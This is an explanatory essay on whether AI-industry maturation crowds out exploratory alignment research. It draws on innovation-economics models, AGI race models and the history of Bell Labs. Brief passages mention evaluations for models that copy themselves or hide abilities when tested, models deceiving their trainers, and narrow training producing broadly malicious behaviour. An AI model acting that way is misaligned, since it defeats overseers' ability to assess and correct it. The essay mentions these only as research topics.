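# Does an industry's maturation shrink the space for exploratory safety research?

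## What the question asks and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. Many alignment researchers work at the companies that build the most capable systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The AI industry is young, and scholars of innovation have long observed that industries change how they do research as they age. Firms try many different designs at first, but later most of them make roughly the same product and their research aims to make it cheaper and more reliable. Some people in AI safety worry that a similar change in AI would leave little room for alignment research that is slow, odd or useless to current products.

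The worry rests on two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that firms in general shift research and development (R&D) toward incremental work as their industry matures. The second is that such a shift in AI would squeeze out unconventional alignment research by depriving it of people, money and computing power.

Either claim can be true without the other. If AI companies turned entirely to refining the models they already sell, a mathematician who studies alignment on a charitable grant might be unaffected, because the companies never funded the work. Even if most industries keep exploring as they mature, AI companies might narrow their own research, and unconventional alignment research could then suffer. It could also suffer in a boom, with no maturation at all, if companies exploring many unconventional ideas offered salaries that few grant-funded researchers could refuse.

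### Maturation and the kinds of research

An industry matures as it moves from many competing designs and firms to a settled design, larger firms, and competition on cost, scale and reliability. In American car making, for example, James Utterback counts more than 100 firms that took part for at least five years, in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*. The number active at one time peaked at 75 in 1923. Of those, 23 had left or merged within two years, and 35 had done so by 1930. Utterback and William Abernathy generalised from such histories to an influential model of innovation over an industry's life.

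A dominant design is the product architecture that most producers and buyers come to take for granted, such as the VHS tape format in home video recorders. In *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*, Murmann and Frenken (2006) reviewed the empirical studies and found several incompatible definitions. The most exact comes from Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman, who require a configuration to win more than half of new sales and keep that share for at least four years. On their view, people can recognise a dominant design only in retrospect.

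The answer also depends on how closely one looks. Among car engines, internal combustion had beaten steam and electricity by 1902, but the V-8 layout became dominant only in the 1930s. The AI industry also looks settled at one level but not at another. Nearly all leading language models are built around the transformer, a type of neural network that dates from 2017, but the methods for training them change from year to year. Scholars also disagree about whether a dominant design causes competition to change or results from changes already under way, so it is an awkward basis for forecasts.

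Exploratory research is work on approaches whose payoff is uncertain, distant or hard to judge in advance. Incremental research improves an established approach, and people expect its results soon and measure them on accepted scales. The development of the light bulb involved both. Inventors looking for a good filament could not know beforehand which material would work, or whether any would. In Utterback's account, the tungsten filament and the vacuum bulb were in place by 1909, and manufacturers improved that design from then until 1955. This incremental work was important, cutting the price of a 60-watt bulb from $1.60 to $0.20 and raising its light output by 175 percent.

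March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, gives the classic explanation of why an organisation might drift from exploration to exploitation, by which he means refining and using what it already knows. Exploitation brings quick, clear benefits, while the benefits of exploration come late, if at all, and often go to somebody other than the unit that took the risk. An organisation that learns from experience will therefore collect more evidence in favour of exploitation. As it gets better at the familiar activity, the reward for doing more of it rises, which reinforces the drift. March points out that an organisation can become so skilled at an inferior method that it shuts out a superior one nobody has practised.

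Product R&D is research on what a firm makes, and process R&D is research on making the same thing better or more cheaply. Ford did product R&D when it developed five different engines between 1905 and 1909, and process R&D when it reworked its factories to turn out the Model T in the millions. Cohen and Klepper (1996), in *Firm Size and the Nature of Innovation within Industries*, argue that a process improvement is harder to sell by itself than a product improvement and brings the firm less growth. Its value therefore depends more on how much the firm already produces. For example, a saving of one cent per bulb is worth more to a firm that makes a hundred million bulbs than to one that makes a thousand.

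Process R&D is not always incremental, since a firm may try a new production method with little idea of whether it will work. Whether an innovation counts as a product or a process also depends on the firm, since an equipment maker's new product is its customer's new process.

Basic research differs from exploratory research, and confusing the two causes trouble because official statistics record basic research but not exploratory research. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the handbook that sets the international definitions for R&D statistics, defines basic research as work "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research has a specific practical aim, and experimental development uses existing knowledge to produce or improve products and processes. These categories do not depend on how risky the work is. The manual requires all R&D to be uncertain in its outcome,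 or at least in the time and money it will take.

One of the manual's examples of applied research is a search through wild potato genomes for genes that resist blight. The search has a practical aim, but it may find nothing that breeders can use. Basic research can also be fairly predictable, as when a laboratory measures one more reaction in a well-understood class. Alignment research nearly always has a purpose in view, however abstract its methods, so much of it would count as applied, or as what the manual terms "oriented basic research". A fall in a company's basic research is therefore at best a rough sign of what is happening to exploration.

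### Conventional and unconventional alignment research

A research agenda is a set of related projects built on one idea of how a problem might be solved. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, describes dozens of agendas. Conventional agendas use the methods that AI companies mainly use and assign staff to.

The most familiar of these methods is training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers adjust the model to give more answers of the kind people preferred. Arb Research groups this with similar techniques as "iterative alignment" and lists the assumptions its supporters have to make, including that models will not easily start deceiving their trainers and that training does not produce an inner process with its own goals. Critics of the approach mostly doubt assumptions like these.

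Evaluations test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, such as whether it could copy itself to another computer or whether it hides its abilities when it detects a test. In red-teaming, researchers attack a model to provoke bad behaviour before users or criminals come across it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has sections on evaluation, specification and verification, which suggests these are now standard work.

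Interpretability also has a largely conventional meaning here: the study of the internal workings of trained AI models. Some researchers try to break a network into parts and work out what each one computes. Others settle for simpler tools such as probes, which read one property from the network's internal activity, such as whether the model is stating something it represents as false.

Interpretability has become respectable since the late 2010s, when a small group of researchers, including Chris Olah, was trying to work out what individual neurons in image-recognition networks responded to. Olah now leads a team at Anthropic, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have interpretability teams. A research agenda can thus stop being unconventional by succeeding, so a decline in the number of unconventional agendas is not by itself bad news.

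Four agendas are good examples of unconventional work. One is agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what goals, beliefs and agency are, which is meant to apply to any advanced AI whatever its design. A typical problem is how a system that rewrites its own code could be sure that its successor will keep the same goals. Researchers hope to prove which kinds of safe system are impossible and what properties any safe system must have, and then to use those results to guide design.

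The mathematical theory of deep learning is an attempt to explain why training produces the networks it does. Its best-known branch in alignment is singular learning theory, which covers models in which many different internal settings produce the same behaviour. Researchers at Timaeus, a group devoted to this approach, use it to look for moments in training when a network's structure changes abruptly. If dangerous traits form at such moments, developers might catch them early. Arb Research classifies this work as interpretability, so it is not clearly separate from conventional research.

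The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, works on formal explanations of neural network behaviour, which it calls heuristic explanations. Researchers usually measure how often a model fails by running it on many inputs and counting the failures, but a failure that occurs once in ten billion cases will almost certainly not appear in a sample of a million. The center's researchers want to use the network's structure to estimate how often such rare failures occur, with a guarantee that the estimate is at least as accurate as one from sampling.

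Steven Byrnes, a researcher funded by the Astera Institute, holds that human social and moral instincts come partly from inborn brain circuits, and wants to find out what those circuits are and how they work. Something like them might then be used in training a future AI that learns the way brains do. Nobody has built that kind of AI yet, so the work is hard to use, or even to test, at a company whose products are language models.

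Unconventional and exploratory research are different things. In 2025 researchers found that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave maliciously in many other contexts. Few had expected this result, which came from ordinary training and testing. An unconventional agenda, meanwhile, can settle into small extensions of its own earlier theorems. Unconventional agendas are all distant from the methods and products of AI companies, which would make them vulnerable if the companies' priorities drew researchers and funding away.

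### Four ways to misread a decline

The share and the amount of exploratory research can move in opposite directions. If a hypothetical field grows from 100 researchers to 1,000, and the number doing exploratory work rises from 40 to 100, the exploratory share falls from 40 percent to 10 percent. The share matters to someone worried about how attention and prestige are divided, while the amount matters to someone who thinks a hard problem needs a certain number of able people working on it.

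Individual firms can also narrow their research while the field as a whole does not. March notes that individuals, organisations and whole social systems each have to balance exploration and exploitation. A company that only refines its product does little harm if universities, charities or start-ups explore in its place, and Utterback observes that major product changes often come from outside the established industry. The company does harm if these outsiders follow its lead or lose their best people to it.

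Another distinction is between capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more, and safety research. A company might abandon speculative work on new architectures but still fund speculative work on alignment, perhaps because regulators or its own staff insist. It might equally do the opposite. Some work is both capability and safety research. Training on human feedback, for example, makes a model safer and also a better product. Cohen and Klepper's reasoning about output, which they applied to manufacturing and not to safety, suggests that a large company would favour alignment methods that improve its deployed models, because it benefits from each improvement across all its existing users. Having more users doesn't make a theorem about self-modifying agents useful to the company any sooner.

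The hardest thing to establish is why an agenda lost its researchers. Incentives may have drawn them away, or they may have tried the agenda, found it inadequate and moved on. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a blog post from March 2026, gives some support to the second explanation. It reports that more capable models have also become better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written rules. If conventional methods are working, researchers may be right to leave an alternative for them. The post adds that alignment has not improved fast enough to match the rising stakes, so there is still a case for alternatives.

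Unconventional agendas also have critics who argue on substance. David Matolcsi, for example, has written about obstacles in the Alignment Research Center's programme. But March's feedback loop would produce a similar record, because the favoured method would show better results partly as a result of many more people having worked on it. The timing of departures helps a little in distinguishing merits from incentives, since leaving after a failed result suggests the former and leaving after a job offer suggests the latter. It also helps to check whether funders with nothing to sell lost interest at the same time.

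### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic and organisational models show that a mechanism is coherent under stated assumptions. In one of March's simulations, 50 members of an organisation hold beliefs about 30 features of the world. Members learn from the organisation's official doctrine, and the organisation updates the doctrine using the beliefs of members who know more than the doctrine contains. When members adopt the doctrine quickly, they soon all think alike. The organisation then has no differing beliefs to improve the doctrine with, and its doctrine ends up less accurate than that of an organisation whose members conform slowly. This is a plausible account of how a research field could narrow, but other evidence is needed to show whether any real field behaves this way.

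Histories of laboratories such as Bell Labs and Xerox PARC include details that models leave out, including who protected the researchers, where the money came from and what ended the protection. But historians tend to write about famous laboratories, and few cover those that explored for decades and found nothing. Statistics on large numbers of firms correct for this bias, but they measure exploration indirectly, through patents, publications or spending on basic research.

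The long records of particular industries can show whether research narrowed as those industries aged. The records for nuclear power and cars also cover safety research, which makes them more comparable to AI alignment research than the others, though the regulation and physical hazards in those industries were very different from those of AI.

Counts of papers, projects and staff are the most direct evidence about alignment itself, but they favour work that leaves a public trace. Arb Research concedes that its own survey tends to "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", and such a survey misses early, half-formed research. Testimony from researchers, unlike counts, can explain why somebody changed fields, though people who feel pushed out have more reason to speak up than people who left content. Funding experiments, which compare researchers or projects under different rules for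 awarding money, come closest to isolating a cause. However, a result from one science may not apply to another, least of all to alignment, where researchers still disagree about what would count as success.

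## Economic models of research as an industry matures

### From fluid to specific

The best-known account of how research changes over an industry's life comes from two papers by William Abernathy and James Utterback, published in 1975 and 1978. They studied product lines together with the processes that make them, and Utterback calls each pairing a productive unit. A small company is usually one unit, but a large company may contain several at different stages, so a forecast about one ageing product line doesn't cover all of the company's research.

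In the fluid phase, a few producers sell products that are crude, expensive and unreliable but do something that certain buyers badly want. Utterback distinguishes target uncertainty, about what the product should do well, from technical uncertainty, about which technology would achieve it. Together they lower the expected value of any one research project. The industry may spend a lot on R&D in total, but it spreads the money across many approaches. The most useful ideas tend to come from people who know the users well.

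Target uncertainty falls as producers and users gain experience, and the industry enters the transitional phase. A firm that knows what its customers want can take bigger risks on how to supply it, so Utterback expects research budgets to grow at this stage and advanced technology to become a major source of new products. He thinks the benefits of R&D probably peak before technical change becomes too expensive and price competition erodes the margins that fund it. Firms may therefore explore technical methods more boldly for a while after they have settled what the product is for.

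The specific phase begins when a dominant design becomes the standard. A few large firms now sell nearly identical products at low margins, from plants they built for those products. Changing the product can mean rebuilding part of the plant, so a change needs a large return to cover its cost, but most of the remaining improvements are small. Utterback notes that scientific methods would be easier to apply at this stage than before, because everyone knows what counts as better. Equipment suppliers often develop the innovations, since they have more to gain from them than the producers do. The established producers are then vulnerable to an outsider with a much better or far cheaper substitute.

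Much of this depends on the cost of changing physical plant, so it is unclear how well the model applies to AI. Developers have spent enormous sums on chips and data centres, but they can train a very different AI model on the same chips. The two kinds of uncertainty apply to AI more easily. Alignment researchers disagree about what would count as success, which is target uncertainty in Utterback's sense, so their field could be in its fluid phase even if the AI industry is not.

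The whole sequence depends on the arrival of a dominant design, so the inconsistent definitions that Murmann and Frenken found matter most here. In one study of four products from their review, helicopters and microcomputers converged on a standard design, as the theory predicts, but aircraft and motorcycles did so only temporarily. Aircraft had a dominant design from 1933 to 1942 and motorcycles from 1937 to 1949, after which variety grew again because both products came to serve more purposes.

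Murmann and Frenken define a dominant design by the parts of a product that affect many of its functions at once. These parts are very hard to change successfully, so once an industry has accepted a set of them, designers look for improvements in other parts, which may still change quickly and attract new firms. If the transformer is a core part of this kind, its dominance is weak evidence about whether safety research has become incremental.

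### How growth tilts a research budget

*Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle* (Klepper, 1996) explains the same pattern without assuming a dominant design. Its explanation relies only on a difference in how the two kinds of research pay off. Suppose a firm makes q units a year and spends r on process R&D, which cuts the cost of each unit by l(r). Its net gain is q·l(r) − r. The firm should keep spending until the last dollar of research saves one dollar over its whole output, which means q·l′(r) = 1, or l′(r) = 1/q. Because research has diminishing returns, l′ falls as r rises, so a firm with a larger q will choose a larger r.

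If l(r) = a√r, then l′(r) = a/(2√r), and setting this equal to 1/q gives r = a²q²/4, so doubling output quadruples spending on process R&D. With a = 0.002, for instance, a firm making a million units spends $1 million on process research and saves $2 on each unit. At two million units, it spends $4 million and saves $4 on each.

In Klepper's model, by contrast, the return on product R&D does not depend on the firm's size, because it comes from buyers who want the new feature, however much of the standard product the firm already sells. Suppose the firm's spending on product research stays at $1 million as the firm grows. When output doubles, the product share of the research budget falls from a half to a fifth, and after another doubling it is about 6 percent. The exact numbers come from the square root, but any formula with diminishing returns shifts the budget in the same direction.

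If exploratory research behaves like product research in Klepper's account, its shrinking share of a big company's budget is not evidence that the company has cut it. In that account, the early entrants grow large, their costs fall, and smaller rivals eventually leave. Each remaining company does as much product research as before, but with fewer companies, the industry tries fewer different ideas. Alignment could suffer from that loss of variety even if every remaining company maintained its exploratory budget.

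Akcigit and Kerr (2012) make a milder version of the argument in *Growth through Heterogeneous Innovations*. In their model, firms do exploration R&D to acquire new product lines and exploitation R&D to improve the lines they have. Exploration grows with firm size, but less strongly than exploitation does.

Mitchell and Skrzypacz (2011), in *A Theory of Market Pioneers*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion by changing one assumption. In Klepper's model, the cost of each kind of research doesn't depend on how much of the other is done, so a boom in process research takes no resources from product research. Mitchell and Skrzypacz assume that both kinds draw on the same pool of scarce researchers, and that each additional recruit costs more than the last.

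In this model, an industry consists of submarkets, such as the various applications of lasers. Whoever can supply a submarket most cheaply earns a fixed profit from it until a rival takes over. A researcher can try to displace the leader in an existing submarket or, at extra cost, open a new one. Both kinds of success bring in the same profit, but some researchers pay extra to pioneer because a new submarket spreads the industry's researchers more thinly, so every leader, including the pioneer, can expect to keep its position for longer. This benefit is substantial when an industry goes from one submarket to two and negligible when it goes from twenty to twenty-one. Pioneering therefore declines in absolute terms and eventually stops, while total research keeps rising. This happens even though the model assumes that good new ideas never run out or get harder to find.

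For alignment, the choice between these two assumptions matters more than anything else in the life-cycle models. If AI companies want to hire the same people to improve models who could do agent foundations, then growth in the companies' research makes those people more expensive for everyone to hire. If they are mostly different people, the companies can grow a great deal without harming the field. Mitchell and Skrzypacz also found that a patient government might prefer to subsidise pioneering research even when both kinds of research benefit consumers equally, because each new submarket strengthens the incentive for later innovation.

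### Learning and the value of a failed trial

March expected organisations to learn to favour exploitation over exploration, which would be effective in the short run but self-destructive in the long run. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* later extended March's simulation, in which members of an organisation learn from its doctrine, and found two partial remedies. Free experimentation helped the organisation learn as long as it was not excessive, and a little staff turnover reduced the harm done when members conformed too fast.

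March's paper also contains a less familiar model, in which only first place is rewarded and competition can favour exploration. Suppose each rival's result is a random draw from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A firm can refine its method and raise its average to 0.5, or explore and keep an average of 0 with twice the spread. Against one rival, refinement wins about 64 percent of the time and exploration 50 percent. Against 99 rivals, refinement wins about 3 percent of the time and exploration about 11 percent, because a slightly higher average is rarely enough to beat the luckiest of many rivals. By this reasoning, a race among many AI companies might favour bold research on capabilities, but the model gives no reason to expect the same for safety research.

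*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) works out when an untested method is worth trying. Suppose a known method succeeds with probability 0.5. A new method is good with probability 0.3, in which case it succeeds with probability 0.9. Otherwise it succeeds with probability 0.1. Its chance of success on a first trial is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, so trying it once instead of the known method reduces expected successes by 0.5 − 0.34 = 0.16.

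The researcher also learns from the trial. If it fails, the researcher goes back to the known method and has lost only that one period. If it succeeds, the new method is probably a good one, and its estimated chance of success rises to about 0.735, which is 0.235 higher than the known method's. A first success has probability 0.34, so the expected gain is 0.34 × 0.235 = 0.08 for each later period. Two later periods exactly offset the expected loss from the trial, so the trial is worthwhile only if more than two count. This assumes that the choice after the first trial is final. A researcher who can still abandon the new method after a later failure comes out slightly ahead with two later periods.

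Manso's own model has only one period after the first. In that case, exploring pays if the new method's initial chance of success is at least p/(1 + Δ), where p is the known method's chance and Δ is how far the new method's chance exceeds p after one success. In the example, this threshold is about 0.405, so exploring doesn't pay at an initial chance of 0.34.

The model has no industry life cycle, but it can easily include one effect of maturity, which is that the known method improves as people work on it. If that method's success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.6, a trial of the new method loses 0.26 at first and gains 0.046 in each later period, so it is worthwhile only if at least six later periods count. At 0.7, a trial only breaks even after thirty. The new method is as promising as it was at the start, but it has become a worse bet because the known method has improved. This is a numerical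 example of March's drift, and up to a point a researcher with a limited horizon is right to go along with it.

The calculation also changes with the number of people who benefit. If three colleagues can all adopt the new method, their combined gain in a single later period is 0.24, which exceeds what one person gives up by trying it. Manso notes that a team should therefore have at least one member sacrifice more for exploration than anyone would alone. But that member has to be willing, which depends on pay and job security.

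Manso therefore adds an employer who must give the employee a reason to choose the new method. Paying for each success pushes the employee toward the known method, and so does firing people who fail. The best contract for exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for later success. Someone who fails at first and then succeeds earns more than someone who does the reverse. The threat of dismissal discourages shirking, but it also discourages trying untested methods. In a laboratory experiment, Ederer and Manso, in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental*, found that this kind of pay produced more innovation than fixed wages or standard performance pay.

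### Why a large firm might still explore

In a 1959 article on the economics of basic research, Richard Nelson gave an early reason to expect large companies to do exploratory research. Nobody can tell beforehand where a basic discovery will be useful, so a firm with a single product will often have no use for its own results, while a firm with many products has more chances to use them. If each product line has an independent 5 percent chance of benefiting from a discovery, a company with twenty lines has a 64 percent chance of using it in at least one. Becker, Hottenrott and Mukherjee (2022) likewise say that larger firms may be better at finding commercial applications for research and at passing knowledge between their products.

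Klepper considers how much of one product a firm makes, which raises the return to process research, while Nelson considers how many kinds of product it makes, which raises the return to research with unpredictable uses. Both often increase as an industry matures. Nelson thought diversified firms could afford more basic research than specialists, but would still do too little because much of the benefit would reach other people.

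An AI company is hard to place on this scale. It may sell one model for thousands of purposes, so an unexpected discovery about training could be profitable in all of them, but the company would not profit in this way from a discovery about a kind of AI it does not build.

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, in papers published in 1989 and 1990, gave a reason for firms to do research even when they cannot keep their discoveries to themselves. A company needs its own researchers to recognise, understand and use valuable ideas from outside, an ability they called absorptive capacity. Economists usually expect firms to do less research when knowledge leaks easily to rivals, but Cohen and Levinthal pointed out that leaks also give each firm more to absorb, and so more reason to employ people who can absorb it. An AI company might therefore keep a few researchers in an unconventional field even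 if it never expects to produce results there itself. It would need only enough researchers to follow the field, and others would have to be actively working in it.

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that an established firm has less to gain from inventing a better product than a newcomer does, because the new product would replace the firm's own sales. If the firm makes $60 million a year from its current product and the better one would make $100 million, the firm would gain only $40 million a year, while a newcomer would gain the full $100 million. Economists call this the replacement effect. In *Big firms have different incentives*, Clancy and Dyèvre suggest that it may explain why Google seems to have underinvested in the technology behind ChatGPT, which threatened the advertising revenue from its search engine.

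Arrow's reasoning implies that exploration will come from entrants, so the effect of maturation depends on whether new firms can still enter. His reasoning applies only to inventions that compete with something the firm already sells. An alignment method that worked for today's models would usually protect a company's revenue, so the replacement effect would not discourage it. The effect would discourage research that might show the current kind of model to be unsafe however much effort went into making it safe, because success would devalue the company's main asset.

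### When the output is safety

All these models concern research whose benefits a firm can at least partly sell. Safety research is different, because much of the benefit of preventing a disaster goes to people who are neither customers nor shareholders. In Klepper's formula, a firm that captures only a fraction s of the value of its research would maximise s·q·l(r) − r, and in the square-root case its best spending would be s²a²q²/4. A firm that captures half the value would therefore spend a quarter as much as one that captures all of it, and a firm that captures a tenth would spend a hundredth as much. The exact figures again depend on the square-root assumption, and a firm might spend more if its managers care about safety or a regulator pushes it to.

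Safety projects differ greatly in how much of their value the firm captures. Making a deployed model less likely to insult or mislead its users brings the firm a large return, but a proof about the properties any safe AI must have can help every developer equally once its author publishes it.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models another problem, competition between firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

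In a simple contest where each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed, going faster improves a firm's chance by a larger proportion when it has more rivals. A lone firm is already certain to win, so extra speed doesn't improve its chance. If one of two equal firms goes 10 percent faster, its chance rises from 50 to 52.4 percent, a relative gain of about 5 percent. If one of ten equal firms does the same, its chance rises from 10 to 10.9 percent, a relative gain of about 9 percent.

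According to UChicago Harris (2026), the model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first, that unsafe AGI could be catastrophic, and that resources spent on speed are unavailable for safety. A catastrophe would harm every firm, including those that stayed out of the race. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI has become negative, because a firm that dropped out would lose its chance of being first and still be exposed to its rivals' mistakes.

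*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* isolates this last step and calls it the cancellation effect. If a disaster would hurt a company equally whoever caused it, the loss counts equally against deploying first and letting a rival do so, and therefore doesn't affect the company's choice between them. Private liability would make the loss affect that choice again, since only the company that deployed the unsafe system would pay.

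In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up the expected arrival of AGI, but the effect on the likelihood of catastrophe changes sign at the critical number of firms. With few competitors, extra resources can make the race safer because firms spend part of them on safety. The model therefore supports limiting the number of firms more clearly than limiting their computing power. A credible promise by one firm to go slower can also lead its rivals to slow down.

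The assumption that safety work slows development is open to doubt, since training on human feedback made models both safer and easier to sell. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development (2019)* offers a weaker assumption, that spending on responsible development may speed up development but does so less than other uses of the money. This may be enough for competition to discourage such spending. Conventional alignment work might often speed up development at least as much as other spending, in which case competition would encourage it. Research with no use in current products clearly speeds it up less.

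It also matters who produces the safety research. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe (2026)*, two firms choose how fast to develop while a safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate that neither controls. Risk appears only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of the threshold. At intermediate levels of danger, two outcomes are stable, one where both firms race and one where both keep pace with the threshold. The firms may still race even when the threshold rises almost as fast as their top speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI (2026)* describes this work and adds that hidden capabilities make the slower outcome harder to sustain. If alignment research comes mainly from universities and charities, this model is the more realistic one, and shifts in company budgets matter less than how fast the companies develop.

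The Chicago result partly eases the worry about maturation, because it implies that an industry that consolidates from many firms to a few should spend a larger share of its resources on safety. But the model does not separate exploratory safety research from other safety spending. If the remaining firms favour safety work that improves their current products, total safety spending could grow while spending on exploratory research did not.

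### Where the predictions conflict

Klepper attributes the shift to process research to firm size, whereas the Abernathy-Utterback model attributes it to the emergence of a dominant design. If size is the cause, large firms should devote a larger share of their research to processes than small firms in the same industry and year, even before any design has become dominant. If a dominant design is the cause, firms of every size should shift at about the same time. AcaWiki's *Technological extinctions of industrial firms* summarises an attempt by Klepper and Kenneth Simons to separate such causes using the timing of shakeouts, when many firms leave an industry. Utterback and Fernando Suárez expected a shakeout to follow a dominant design, whereas Jovanovic and MacDonald expected it to follow one major innovation that most firms failed to master. Researchers could use dated records of designs,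 inventions and exits to decide between these two explanations, provided they define a dominant design before looking at the exits.

Klepper's dispute with Mitchell and Skrzypacz is about the amount firms spend on new kinds of product, so data on shares of spending cannot settle it. Better evidence would be each surviving firm's spending on new kinds of product, adjusted for inflation, as the firm grows. Flat or rising spending would favour Klepper, and an absolute fall would favour Mitchell and Skrzypacz. Data on researchers' pay would also help. If incremental and pioneering research draw on the same pool of talent, expanding incremental research should make hiring for pioneering work more expensive and lead some pioneering researchers to switch. Statistical tests on patents address parts of this dispute, but patents record few process improvements and no salaries.

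Comparing firms with equal sales but different numbers of product lines would test Nelson's argument against Klepper's. Nelson's argument implies that the diversified firms do more basic research, while Klepper's gives no reason to expect a difference. A company that sells half its divisions but keeps its main product would be a good natural experiment. Testing Arrow's prediction requires data on entrants as well as established firms, because newcomers can keep exploring after every established firm has stopped.

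For AI, the models conflict most clearly over the effect of the number of competitors. In March's contest for first place, more rivals make high-variance research more attractive, while in the Chicago model more rivals reduce the share devoted to safety. Both could be true, in which case an industry with many competitors would explore new capabilities boldly and neglect safety. Consolidation would then make capability research more cautious and safety research better funded. This is nearly the opposite of the usual worry about maturation, which is that consolidation will hurt all speculative research, including safety research.

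To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need figures on how each AI company divides its staff and computing power among capabilities, conventional safety and exploratory safety, before and after rivals enter, merge or fail. The split between conventional and exploratory safety is the most important and the hardest to observe. If a company reported only a total for safety, outsiders could not tell whether its exploratory safety research had grown, shrunk or disappeared.

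## Bell Labs and Xerox PARC

The American telephone industry was very mature by the 1950s. American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T) owned or controlled 98 percent of the country's long-distance facilities and 85 percent of its local ones, according to Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*. Its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, made more than 90 percent of the equipment. Maturity alone did not end exploration in this group of companies, known as the Bell System. Researchers at its laboratory, Bell Labs, invented the transistor and the solar cell and founded information theory.

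Xerox dominated the office copier market when it opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970. Within a few years, researchers there had built a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical screen. Bell Labs and PARC are standard examples in arguments about corporate research, and both later shrank or changed hands.

### How a telephone monopoly paid for science

When AT&T set up Bell Labs in 1925, nobody knew which sciences would matter for electrical communication, so the company supported basic science alongside its everyday engineering. It assumed that some part of the large Bell System would eventually use the results. Harold Arnold, the first head of research, listed fields from metallurgy and optics to physiology and psychology. This was Nelson's argument about diversified firms in practice, and it was wasteful, as he would have predicted. A federal investigation in 1934 found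 that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used only 4,225.

AT&T could afford the waste because of how regulators set its prices. Under rate-of-return regulation, a company may charge enough to cover its approved costs and earn a set return on its capital. If a company with 50 million subscribers spends an extra $10 million on research and the regulator accepts this as a cost, the company can recover the money by charging each subscriber 20 cents more a year. A company with competitors would have to take the money out of its profits or risk losing customers by raising prices. MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs*, from the late 1990s, describes the arrangement as a "research tax" on every call.

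Bell Labs grew with the telephone business, but its staff grew more slowly than AT&T's revenue. Watzinger and colleagues put the staff at 6,000 in 1950 and 15,000 in 1965, a rise of 150 percent. Over the same period, AT&T's operating revenue rose about 240 percent, from $3.2 billion to $11 billion.

Only a small minority of Bell Labs employees did open-ended research. In the late 1990s, about 1,300 of roughly 24,000 employees worked in research, and the rest developed products and systems. The proportion in research had always been small, according to MIT Technology Review. But researchers had a great deal of freedom. Dick Slusher, a physicist who spent 41 years at Bell Labs, told Feder (2008), in *The bell tolls for Bell Labs*, that for 30 of those years the only criterion was "Do good physics".

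The Bell System was much less adventurous in what it sold than in its research, and its exploratory work often stopped before it reached customers. Clarence Hickman developed an answering machine at Bell Labs in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared that customers would use the telephone less if someone might record them. Schnitzer and Watzinger (2023) add in *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* that the company took seven decades to offer a telephone in any colour but black. Arrow's replacement effect predicts this behaviour in a firm with an existing business to protect.

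### The 1956 decree

In 1949 the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against a break-up, and the government and AT&T settled in January 1956. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its 7,820 existing patents, 1.3 percent of all US patents in force, free of charge. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

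Watzinger and colleagues used the settlement to test whether a dominant firm's patents hold back other inventors. They matched 4,533 Bell patents published before the lawsuit with about 70,000 patents owned by others that had the same publication year, technical class, and number of citations before 1949. They counted how often later patents by other companies cited each group. The two groups were cited at similar rates until 1954. The Bell patents were cited more often starting in 1955, the year after AT&T offered in the settlement talks to license all its patents for reasonable royalties. The gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

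Between 1955 and 1960, other companies cited the Bell patents about 17 percent more than they would have without the decree. Citations from young, small companies and individual inventors rose by 32 percent. Those from everyone else rose by about 6 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. Four large companies already had patent agreements with Bell, so the decree did not affect them, and their citations did not increase. This makes it unlikely that citations rose only because the Bell patents covered fields that were growing quickly.

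Nearly all the extra citations came from outside telecommunications. Free patents were of little use to a company that wanted to make telephone equipment, because Bell's operating companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric. In the published version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) also report a lasting increase in innovation that was confined to other markets. An alignment researcher outside the AI companies could be in a similar position, free to use a published method but unable to apply it without access to the most capable models.

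Bell Labs kept growing after the 1956 decree. New patents could still earn reasonable royalties, and regulators still let AT&T recover its research costs, so the company had little reason to cut back on research. But because the decree barred it from entering any business other than telecommunications, AT&T narrowed its research toward that field, and the share of its patents there rose.

### The 1984 break-up

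The government sued again in 1974, and this time it won a break-up. The parties announced the settlement in January 1982, and on 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional firms. These firms could buy equipment from anyone. The Bell System bought 92 percent of its equipment from Western Electric in 1982, but the share fell to 58 percent by 1986. The number of American companies making telephone apparatus rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

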